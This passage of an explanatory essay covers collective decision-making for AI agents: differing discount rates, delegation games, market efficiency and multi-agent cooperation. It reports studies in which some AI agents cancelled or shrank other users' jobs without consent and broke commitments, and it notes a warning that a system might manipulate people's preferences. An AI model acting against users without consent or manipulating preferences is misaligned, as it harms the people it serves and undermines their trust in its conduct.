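Tomorrow it ranks them by aU<sub>A</sub> + bU<sub>B</sub>. Dynamic consistency requires this ranking to match today's. If Ann's and Bob's utilities can vary independently, the rankings match only if today's expression, aγ<sub>A</sub>U<sub>A</sub> + bγ<sub>B</sub>U<sub>B</sub>, is a multiple of tomorrow's. The multiplier γ is the agent's own discount factor. Then aγ<sub>A</sub> = γa and bγ<sub>B</sub> = γb, so Ann's and Bob's discount factors must both equal γ.

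### From inconsistency to inefficiency

Endless play is bad for the total but still Pareto-efficient, because it is Ann's favourite plan. An example from economics shows how inconsistency can make everyone worse off.

Jackson and Yariv (2011), in *Collective Dynamic Choice*, imagine a couple called Constantine and Patience, whose discount factors are 0.5 and 0.8. Each can get 10 units of utility today or 15 tomorrow. A planner who adds up their discounted utilities gets 20 for today and 15 × (0.5 + 0.8) = 19.5 for tomorrow, and so chooses today. If we postpone both options by a day, the totals become 13 and 13.35, and the planner prefers to wait.

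Suppose the couple can have 10 each tomorrow without giving anything up. Alternatively, each can give up 0.1 today for the right to choose tomorrow between 10 at once and 15 a day later. The planner takes the second option because the later 15s are worth 13.35 in total today, or 13.15 after subtracting the 0.2, while the 10s are worth 13. The next day it recalculates and takes the 10s, so each person has given up 0.1 for something they could have had anyway.

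Jackson and Yariv prove that this kind of inconsistency is hard to avoid. They assume that everyone experiences the same stream of consumption, prefers more consumption to less, and discounts it at a constant rate. If people's discount factors all differ, any sufficiently smooth collective utility function that is time-consistent and respects unanimous preferences must copy one person's preferences. As with Mongin's theorem about beliefs, the result holds even for a single preference profile.

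A compromise discount factor fails because people can agree for different reasons. Suppose one person cares only about the first period and another cares equally about all three. The planner uses a discount factor of 0.5, halfway between 0 and 1. Consider this change in consumption:

| | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 | Value of the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change | +1 | −6 | +6 | |
| Impatient person's weights | 1 | 0 | 0 | +1 |
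| Patient person's weights | 1 | 1 | 1 | +1 |
| Planner's weights | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.5 |

Both people want the change, but the planner rejects it. With only two periods and the same utility function for everyone, a planner using an average discount factor would have respected every unanimous preference.

Majority voting doesn't solve the problem either. Jackson and Yariv show that votes on streams of consumption can form a Condorcet cycle even when people differ only in patience, so the voter with the median discount factor won't necessarily get their way.

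They also asked people in a laboratory to choose on behalf of others with different discount factors. About three-quarters of these planners showed a present bias, meaning that they were less willing to wait when the earlier reward was immediate. Fewer than 2% were time-consistent. Coloured tokens with different exchange rates represented the periods, so nobody had to wait. This suggests that the bias came from how the planners combined other people's interests rather than from their own impatience.

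Zuber's *The aggregation of preferences* (2011) reaches a similar conclusion when people can have separate streams of consumption. If a collective ranking respects the Pareto principle, is time-consistent and doesn't depend on history, it must be a weighted sum of individual utilities. If it is also *stationary*, meaning that postponing two options by the same amount of time never changes their order, everyone must have the same constant discount rate.

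### Letting the weights change

Millner and Heal (2018), in *Time consistency and time invariance in collective intertemporal choice*, argue that Jackson and Yariv's definition of time consistency is too strong. It combines stationarity with *time invariance*, which requires the planner to rank future streams in the same way whatever the date. But a plan can remain the best plan without either property if the planner changes people's weights as time passes.

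Pitis's solution for AI agents uses the same rule. After each step, the agent multiplies each person's weight by that person's discount factor. This makes the reward depend on history, but the agent needs to track only one extra number per objective, not the full history.

In the work and play example, one more day of play gives Ann 0.5 and reduces the value of work to Bob by 0.3, from 3.00 to 2.70. The agent should therefore play only while Ann's weight is more than 0.6 times Bob's. The weights start equal, so it plays on the first day. By the second day, Ann's relative weight has fallen to 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56, so the agent starts work and never goes back to play.

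These weights favour whoever is more patient, whereas the weights that shifted with evidence favoured whoever predicted better. After ten days, Ann's weight is about 0.3% of Bob's. Ann has already had the early reward she cared about most, although her small weight looks unfair if we consider the next day alone.

An example from Millner and Heal's earlier *Collective Intertemporal Choice* (2016) supports this defence. Two 60-year-old twins, impatient Ada and patient Bertha, inherit a fortune. A planner gives each of them half, and Ada spends hers much faster. If the planner came back ten years later and gave the twins equal weight again, it would take some of Bertha's savings and give them to Ada. Most people would think that unfair to Bertha.

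The defence is weaker when people don't control their own shares. Ann may never have agreed to give up her influence in return for one day of play, and on the tenth day she cares about that day as much as she once cared about the first. The rule also depends on the starting date. If Cara joins after ten full days with the same preferences as Ann and the same weight as Bob, she counts more than 350 times as much as Ann. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026) gives a reason to doubt this reliance on the starting date. It treats one person at different times as several selves and proves that measuring total welfare by the first self's utility can violate a Pareto condition across the selves.

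Pitis also discusses a compromise called *historical discounting*, which reduces the influence of the past. Suppose the agent applies the usual rule each day and then moves Ann's relative weight part of the way back to 1. If it moves the weight halfway back, the weight never falls below 0.69, and the agent plays forever. If it moves the weight only a twentieth of the way back, the weight is about 0.58 on the second day, and the agent starts work on time. Ann keeps more influence than under the original rule, but the agent loses the guarantee of dynamic consistency. Millner and Heal prove that, for a weighted sum of utilities, only the original rule provides this guarantee.

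### Counting later generations

Changing whose agreement counts can also avoid the impossibility. Feng and Ke (2018), in *Social Discounting and Intergenerational Pareto*, assume that each person lives for one period but also cares about later generations' consumption. Their planner must respect a preference only if everyone in the current generation and all later ones shares it.

Feng and Ke prove that such a planner can use a single, constant discount factor and still give some weight to every person in every generation. If everyone has the same tastes and discounts at a constant rate, the planner's discount factor only has to be higher than the least patient person's. If tastes differ enough and the time horizon is long, it must be higher than the most patient person's.

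Adding up only the current generation's preferences produces a planner that is impatient now and more patient about the distant future. Including later generations can cancel out this present bias. They give no weight to what happened before they were born, so each one adds weight only to its own period and the periods after it.

The planner may overrule everyone now alive, for example by stopping them from ruining the environment even if they all want to. Feng and Ke see this as an advantage, and for climate policy it probably is. It would be harder to justify for an AI agent that manages a couple's savings. The developer could count the couple's future selves as later generations, but the agent might then refuse a holiday that both of them want for the sake of those future selves, who might value the memories.

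### Chatbots and long-running agents

Ordinary RLHF gives one reward to each finished answer. If annotators disagree about whether a chatbot should recommend saving or spending, their patience affects which answer they prefer. The developer can still treat this like any other disagreement, because the model makes no later choice that could contradict the first.

The problem can return if people ask repeatedly. Suppose Constantine and Patience consult a chatbot that adds up their utilities and remembers nothing. Whenever they ask about a reward available today, it tells them to take the 10. Whenever they ask about one available tomorrow, it tells them to wait for the 15. Each answer is reasonable by itself, but anyone who follows the advice will keep planning to save and never save.

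How much this matters depends on how long the decisions last. Suppose one person discounts benefits by 5% a year and another by 20%. Over one day, their discounts are about 0.01% and 0.06%, so an agent that spends a day writing software can ignore the difference. Over 30 years, the less patient person's relative weight falls to about 0.6% of its starting value, which could be important for an agent that manages a pension fund or helps plan a country's energy supply.

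*Social Welfare under Heterogeneous Time Preferences* (Bahmani, Paul and colleagues, 2026) studies how to compute good plans for such agents. In its example, Alice and Bob own a hotel that pays each of them \$3 million a year. If they expand it, each loses \$1 million that year and gets \$6 million a year afterward. Alice's discount factor is 2/3 and Bob's is 1/3. The table gives the discounted value of each plan in millions of dollars.

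| When they expand | Alice | Bob | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediately | 11.0 | 2.0 | 13.0 |
| After one year | 10.3 | 3.7 | 14.0 |
| After two years | 9.9 | 4.2 | 14.1 |
| After three years | 9.6 | 4.4 | 14.0 |
| Never | 9.0 | 4.5 | 13.5 |

The best plan is to wait two years. An agent that redid the calculation every year would always wait two more years and never expand. An agent that can't count the years does better by expanding with a 25% chance each year, which gives a total of about 13.7.

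Bahmani and colleagues prove that an agent needs to remember only the current state and the number of steps taken. In the long run, it should do what the most patient person wants and use the others' preferences only to break ties. If the discount factors aren't too close together, a computer can find the best plan in polynomial time, so the work grows manageably with the size of the problem. Without a step counter, the best plan gives a worse result and is NP-hard to find, which means there is probably no efficient method for finding it.

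Their algorithm worked on randomly generated problems with up to 100,000 states, although the reported time for the largest problems excludes the step that finds the long-run plan. It also needs everyone's rewards and discount factors, and the probability that each action leads to each state. An AI agent that manages real investments doesn't have exact values for any of these. *Welfarist Control Design* (2026) lists differences in patience among the open challenges for systems that control shared resources, and notes that standard learning methods such as Q-learning don't directly extend to every way of measuring collective welfare.

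People may also become more or less patient while an agent is running. The agent could then update the discount factors it uses for them, but it might also influence how patient they are. *Pluralistic Alignment Over Time* (2024) warns that a system could have an incentive to manipulate people into having less diverse preferences, because these may be easier to satisfy. If Bob came to care as little about the future as Ann does, the agent would no longer need to change their weights.

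## Would giving each person their own AI system avoid the problem?

If Ann and Bob each had their own AI system, neither system would have to combine their preferences. Around 2022, someone asked on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, what alignment would look like in such a world. They wanted to know whether many AI systems, individuals and groups could reach a Pareto-efficient equilibrium, or whether someone had proved that they can't. The only person who answered pointed to organisations that study conflict between AI systems but didn't know of any realistic models.

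There is no general proof either way, because some situations have efficient equilibria and others don't. The answer depends largely on whether one person's system affects anyone else.

### Answers that affect only the user

Gârbacea argues that personalization is a "genuine Pareto improvement" over training one model on everyone's preferences. If 60% of users like direct answers and 40% like careful caveats, a shared model will tend to be direct, but personal models can give every user their first choice. Arrow's theorem doesn't rule this out, because each model follows only one person's ranking.

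Personalization also seems to require little hardware. Gârbacea cites a system that runs thousands of small user-specific add-ons to a language model on a single graphics processor. On LaMP, a benchmark for personalized text, personalized models did 15–30% better on average than non-personalized ones, but some users may still have been worse off.

Large numbers of private conversations can affect people who aren't part of them. If everyone's chatbot confirms what they already believe, public debate may suffer. Shared models have side effects too. Gârbacea cites a study in which prolonged use of language models led to nearly 70% more essays that stayed neutral on contested questions. A personal model could also change what its user wants, in which case the user's later satisfaction would be weak evidence that the model served them well.

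### Loyal agents can make everyone worse off

The conflict returns when AI agents act in a shared world. Suppose Ann and Bob each have an agent that runs jobs on the same computer. Each agent can take turns or flood the queue with requests. The table shows the utility each person gets.

| | Bob's agent takes turns | Bob's agent floods the queue |
|---|---|---|
| Ann's agent takes turns | Ann 0.95, Bob 0.95 | Ann 0, Bob 1 |
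| Ann's agent floods the queue | Ann 1, Bob 0 | Ann 0.05, Bob 0.05 |

Ann gets more if her agent floods the queue, whatever Bob's agent does, and the same is true for Bob. Two perfectly loyal agents therefore both flood it, and each person gets 0.05 instead of 0.95. This is a prisoner's dilemma, like Ann and Bob's choice of chatbot filters. A single system that added up their utilities would have them take turns.

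Sourbut, Hammond and Wood (2024), in *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games*, use a prisoner's dilemma to prove that people can lose almost everything even if their agents are rational and share their preferences exactly. People would do better in this game with slightly less loyal agents. If each agent gave the other person's utility 6% as much weight as its own user's, it would cooperate by taking turns, whatever the other agent did.

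Similar interests don't guarantee a good outcome either. In the traveller's dilemma, an airline loses two identical suitcases, and each owner claims between \$2 and \$100. The airline pays each owner the lower of the two claims. If the claims differ, it adds \$2 to the lower claimant's payment and subtracts \$2 from the other's. The two payments never differ by more than \$4, so the owners' interests are almost the same. But if one claims \$100, the other can get \$101 by claiming \$99. The same reasoning applies to each lower claim down to \$2, so the only equilibrium is for both to claim \$2.

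### Alignment, cooperation and calibration

Sourbut and colleagues call these situations *delegation games*. Each person has one agent, and only the agents act. Every outcome has a utility for each person and a possibly different utility for each agent. Three measures help explain how well the people do:

- *Alignment* compares a person's preferences with their agent's. It is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are opposite.
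- *Cooperation* is 0 if the agents are only guaranteed to do as well as in their worst equilibrium, and 1 if they achieve the highest average agent utility possible.
- *Calibration* compares the size of each person's utilities with the size of their agent's. It is perfect if the ratio is the same for everyone.

In a worked example, two self-driving cars choose between a motorway and a beach road. The passengers have no conflict, because both do best if the first car takes the beach road and the second takes the motorway, which gives them utilities of 4 and 6. But the first car overvalues the motorway, and its alignment with its passenger is only 1/3. So both cars take the motorway, and the passengers get 2 and 3.

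If each agent responds perfectly to the others, the main theorem says that

$$\hat w_\star - \hat w \;\le\; \frac{4K}{n}\sum_i \hat m_i(1-A_i) \;+\; r\,(1-C)(w_\star-w_0) \;+\; R.$$

The left-hand side is the gap between the highest average utility the n people could get and the average they actually get. The first term on the right is the possible loss from poor alignment, where Aᵢ is the alignment of person i's agent, m̂ᵢ is the size of that person's utilities and K is a constant. The second is the possible loss from poor cooperation, where C measures cooperation, w⋆ − w₀ is the gap between the agents' best average and their worst equilibrium, and r converts agents' utilities into people's. R is the effect of poor calibration, which is zero when calibration is perfect.

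If all three measures are perfect, people get the highest possible average utility. The inequality only sets an upper limit on the loss, so it doesn't show that people always lose when one measure is low. For example, a badly aligned agent might do the right thing by luck. But examples such as the prisoner's dilemma show that the highest average utility is no longer guaranteed if one of the three is missing.

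Efficiency is easier to guarantee because it doesn't need calibration. Suppose the agents can choose X, which gives Ann a utility of 1 and Bob 0, or Y, which gives Ann 0 and Bob 5. If Ann's agent multiplies her utilities by ten and Bob's agent uses his unchanged, the agents' total is 10 for X and 5 for Y. They choose X, which is efficient but gives Ann and Bob a lower average utility than Y. Sourbut and colleagues prove that perfectly aligned and fully cooperative agents always reach an efficient outcome. Any change that helped one person and hurt no one would raise the agents' total, which is already as high as possible.

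This answers the forum question positively, but it relies on the demanding assumption that the agents have already solved the problem of cooperation.

### How well do AI agents cooperate?

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared a single AI agent serving several users with a team in which each user had their own agent. The study tested up to five models in 77 scenarios across four simulated settings. Users had different goals but shared a limited resource, so not everyone could get everything they wanted. The table gives results for two Anthropic models, using teams whose agents could message each other.

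| Setting and score | Opus 5, single agent | Opus 5, team | Sonnet 5, single agent | Sonnet 5, team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers sharing a computing budget: value of finished jobs | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Programmers sharing test machines before a deadline: value of merged code | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Patients sharing a full clinic calendar: urgent patients seen in time and displaced patients rebooked | 84.3% | 70.5% | 74.2% | 65.3% |

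The first two rows show results as percentages of the best possible result. In the fourth setting, personal assistants arranged a group meal or trip, and a single agent honoured a particular user's request about twice as often as a team did.

Selfishness doesn't explain all of these failures. As teams sharing the computing budget grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever did anything fell from 66% to 10%. An agent that does nothing usually gets nothing for its own user. In the personal assistant setting, the agent that placed the order or booking had nearly always been sent the user's request, but the message had reached its context by then in only 47–67% of cases. LaCroix makes the related point that an agent can fail the person delegating to it, even when they share the same goals, because they have different information.

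Some agents acted at other users' expense. OpenAI's GPT models and Alibaba's Qwen model cancelled or shrank other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, Sonnet 5 did so about 0.6 times per run, and Opus 5 never did. Runs with this interference usually had higher total scores than other runs of the same scenario, so the total can improve even when some users have good reason to complain.

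Simple changes often helped. In the clinic, Paliskara and colleagues told agents to insist on a same-day appointment for urgent patients, to act on information about a patient even if another caller provided it, and to book before ending the call. These instructions raised the Opus 5 team's score to 95.3%, above the single agent's. For the personal assistants, the researchers reran failed cases with a rule that blocked an agent from placing an order until it had read its messages. Opus 5 teams then honoured the request 73.1% of the time, compared with 45.5% when they tried again without the rule.

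The study measured total value or whether agents met particular requests, not Pareto efficiency. A team of agents can produce less total value than a single agent and still do better for some users. The single agent also saw everyone's requests, which made its task easier, and it didn't have to deal with users who lied. Language models helped write the scenarios, and nobody checked the AI judgments about consent against human ones. Even so, the results are good evidence that giving everyone a capable agent doesn't by itself produce good group outcomes.

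### When markets are efficient

Prices can coordinate people without a shared planner. The first welfare theorem says that a competitive equilibrium, where supply equals demand at the going prices, is Pareto-efficient under these assumptions:

- Everything that matters to people has a price, including side effects on others.
- Nobody can influence prices on their own.
- People choose what they like best within their budgets, and some small change in what they buy would always make them better off.
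- Firms maximise profit.

*Post-AGI Economies* (Perrier, 2026) sets out the proof. Suppose another feasible allocation were better for Ann and no worse for anyone else. Ann's new share must cost more than her old one, or she would have bought it. Everyone else's share must cost at least as much as before, or they could have afforded something slightly better. The new allocation therefore costs more in total. But firms already produce the most valuable output they can at these prices, so no such allocation is feasible.

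Charging for computing time could stop Ann's and Bob's agents from flooding the queue. The theorem fits a market with thousands of users better than one with two, because Ann and Bob could each influence the price. It also allows very unequal outcomes. If Ann has nearly all the money, she may get nearly all the computing time.

Perrier describes three ways AI agents can break the theorem's conditions. A shopping agent may buy the wrong things because it has learned its user's preferences imperfectly. A company's AI system may manipulate what customers want, which is a side effect without a price. AI-generated evidence may make fraudulent goods look authentic, so that they sell at the same price as genuine ones.

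Perrier also gives a limit on how much the shopping agent's user can lose. If the agent values every affordable option within 5 points of how the user values it, on the same scale, the user loses at most 10 points. The loss reaches 10 only if the agent overrates its choice by 5 and underrates the best option by 5.

Perrier proves that efficiency returns if prices or institutions deal with all of these problems. This is nearly the original theorem, since it assumes the new problems are solved. Perrier accepts that these problems are familiar kinds of market failure but argues that AI could make them much more common. A market that violates one of the theorem's conditions may still be efficient, but the theorem no longer guarantees it.

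### Private information

Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that private information can make efficient trade impossible. Suppose Ann owns an hour of computing time that Bob might buy, and each knows only how much the hour is worth to them. Efficiency requires a sale whenever Bob values the hour more than Ann does. No procedure can guarantee this in equilibrium if both are free to walk away and nobody subsidises the deal. The theorem assumes that the two values are independent, that each can fall anywhere in a continuous range, and that the ranges overlap. It also assumes that Ann and Bob care only about their expected gain, measured in money.

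Ann and Bob both gain by bluffing about their values, as people do under rules that aren't strategyproof. A procedure could remove any gain from lying by charging Bob the value Ann reports and paying Ann the value Bob reports, but someone else would have to pay the difference. If both values are equally likely to be anywhere from \$0 to \$100, the difference averages about \$17.

Without a subsidy, the best procedure in this example leads to a sale only when Bob's value is at least \$25 higher than Ann's. It still achieves about 84% of the possible gains from trade, so the theorem rules out perfect efficiency but not a fairly good result. Loyal AI agents face the same problem, because an agent that bargains well for Bob will hide how much he is willing to pay. The theorem wouldn't apply if the agents could verify each other's values, but Ann and Bob may not want their agents to reveal those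 values.

### Teamwork

The economist Bengt Holmström found a different obstacle in 1982. A team produces something together, each member bears the burden of their own effort, and nobody can observe how much effort the others put in. If the members divide exactly what they produce, no way of dividing it gives an efficient equilibrium. The theorem assumes that effort can vary smoothly and that more effort always produces more.

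Suppose Ann and Bob each pay for an agent to work on a joint project, and they split the project's value equally. Each unit of effort adds \$1 to that value, and e units cost e²/2 dollars. If both put in one unit, they share \$2 and each has \$0.50 left after costs. But each receives only half of any extra value they create, so both put in half a unit and each has about \$0.38 left.

Each person would make full effort only if they received the whole of every extra dollar, and the project can't pay out the same dollar twice. An outsider could fix this by taking the output, paying *each* person its full value and charging each a fixed fee of \$1. At full effort, the outsider pays out \$4, collects \$2 in fees, keeps the \$2 of output and breaks even. However, the outsider loses a dollar for every extra dollar the team produces, so they have a reason to sabotage the project.

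AI agents might avoid Holmström's problem more easily than human workers. If a reliable log records how much useful work each agent did, Ann and Bob can base their payments on it.

### Binding agreements

Ann's and Bob's agents could escape the prisoner's dilemma by agreeing to take turns, if the computer then rejected any request that broke the agreement. They might not need the computer to enforce it. In 2004, the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz showed how programs that can read each other's code could cooperate. For example, each agent could run a program that takes turns if the other agent's program is identical and otherwise floods the queue. If both run this program, each person gets 0.95. If Ann changes her agent's program, Bob's floods the queue and she gets at most 0.05. But it is also an equilibrium for both programs to always flood the queue, so being able to read each other's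 code doesn't guarantee cooperation.

If agents knew everything relevant and could enforce any agreement without using any resources, they would have no good reason to settle on an inefficient one, since another agreement would be better for someone and worse for no one. They could still fail to agree, because an agent that can make binding promises can also make binding threats. Ann's agent might commit to flooding the queue unless she gets four turns out of five, while Bob's agent makes the same threat to get four turns for him. If neither can back down, both flood the queue.

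Private information can prevent efficient agreements here too, because the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem applies to bargaining that ends in a binding contract. An agreement can also be efficient for the people who make it but bad for other people. For example, if the agents of two competing shops agree to raise prices, the shops' customers pay more.

Some evidence also suggests that AI agents don't reliably keep their promises. On *CooperBench*, a benchmark for coding agents, success was 30% lower on average when agents worked together than when they worked individually, partly because they broke their commitments even when they could communicate.

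Rules that a platform enforces, like the one that made agents read their messages before ordering, may therefore work better than promises between agents. But someone has to choose the rules. The rule for the shared computer could be to give Ann and Bob equal time, favour whoever has the more urgent job, or sell time to the highest bidder. All three could be efficient, and Ann and Bob may disagree about which to use.
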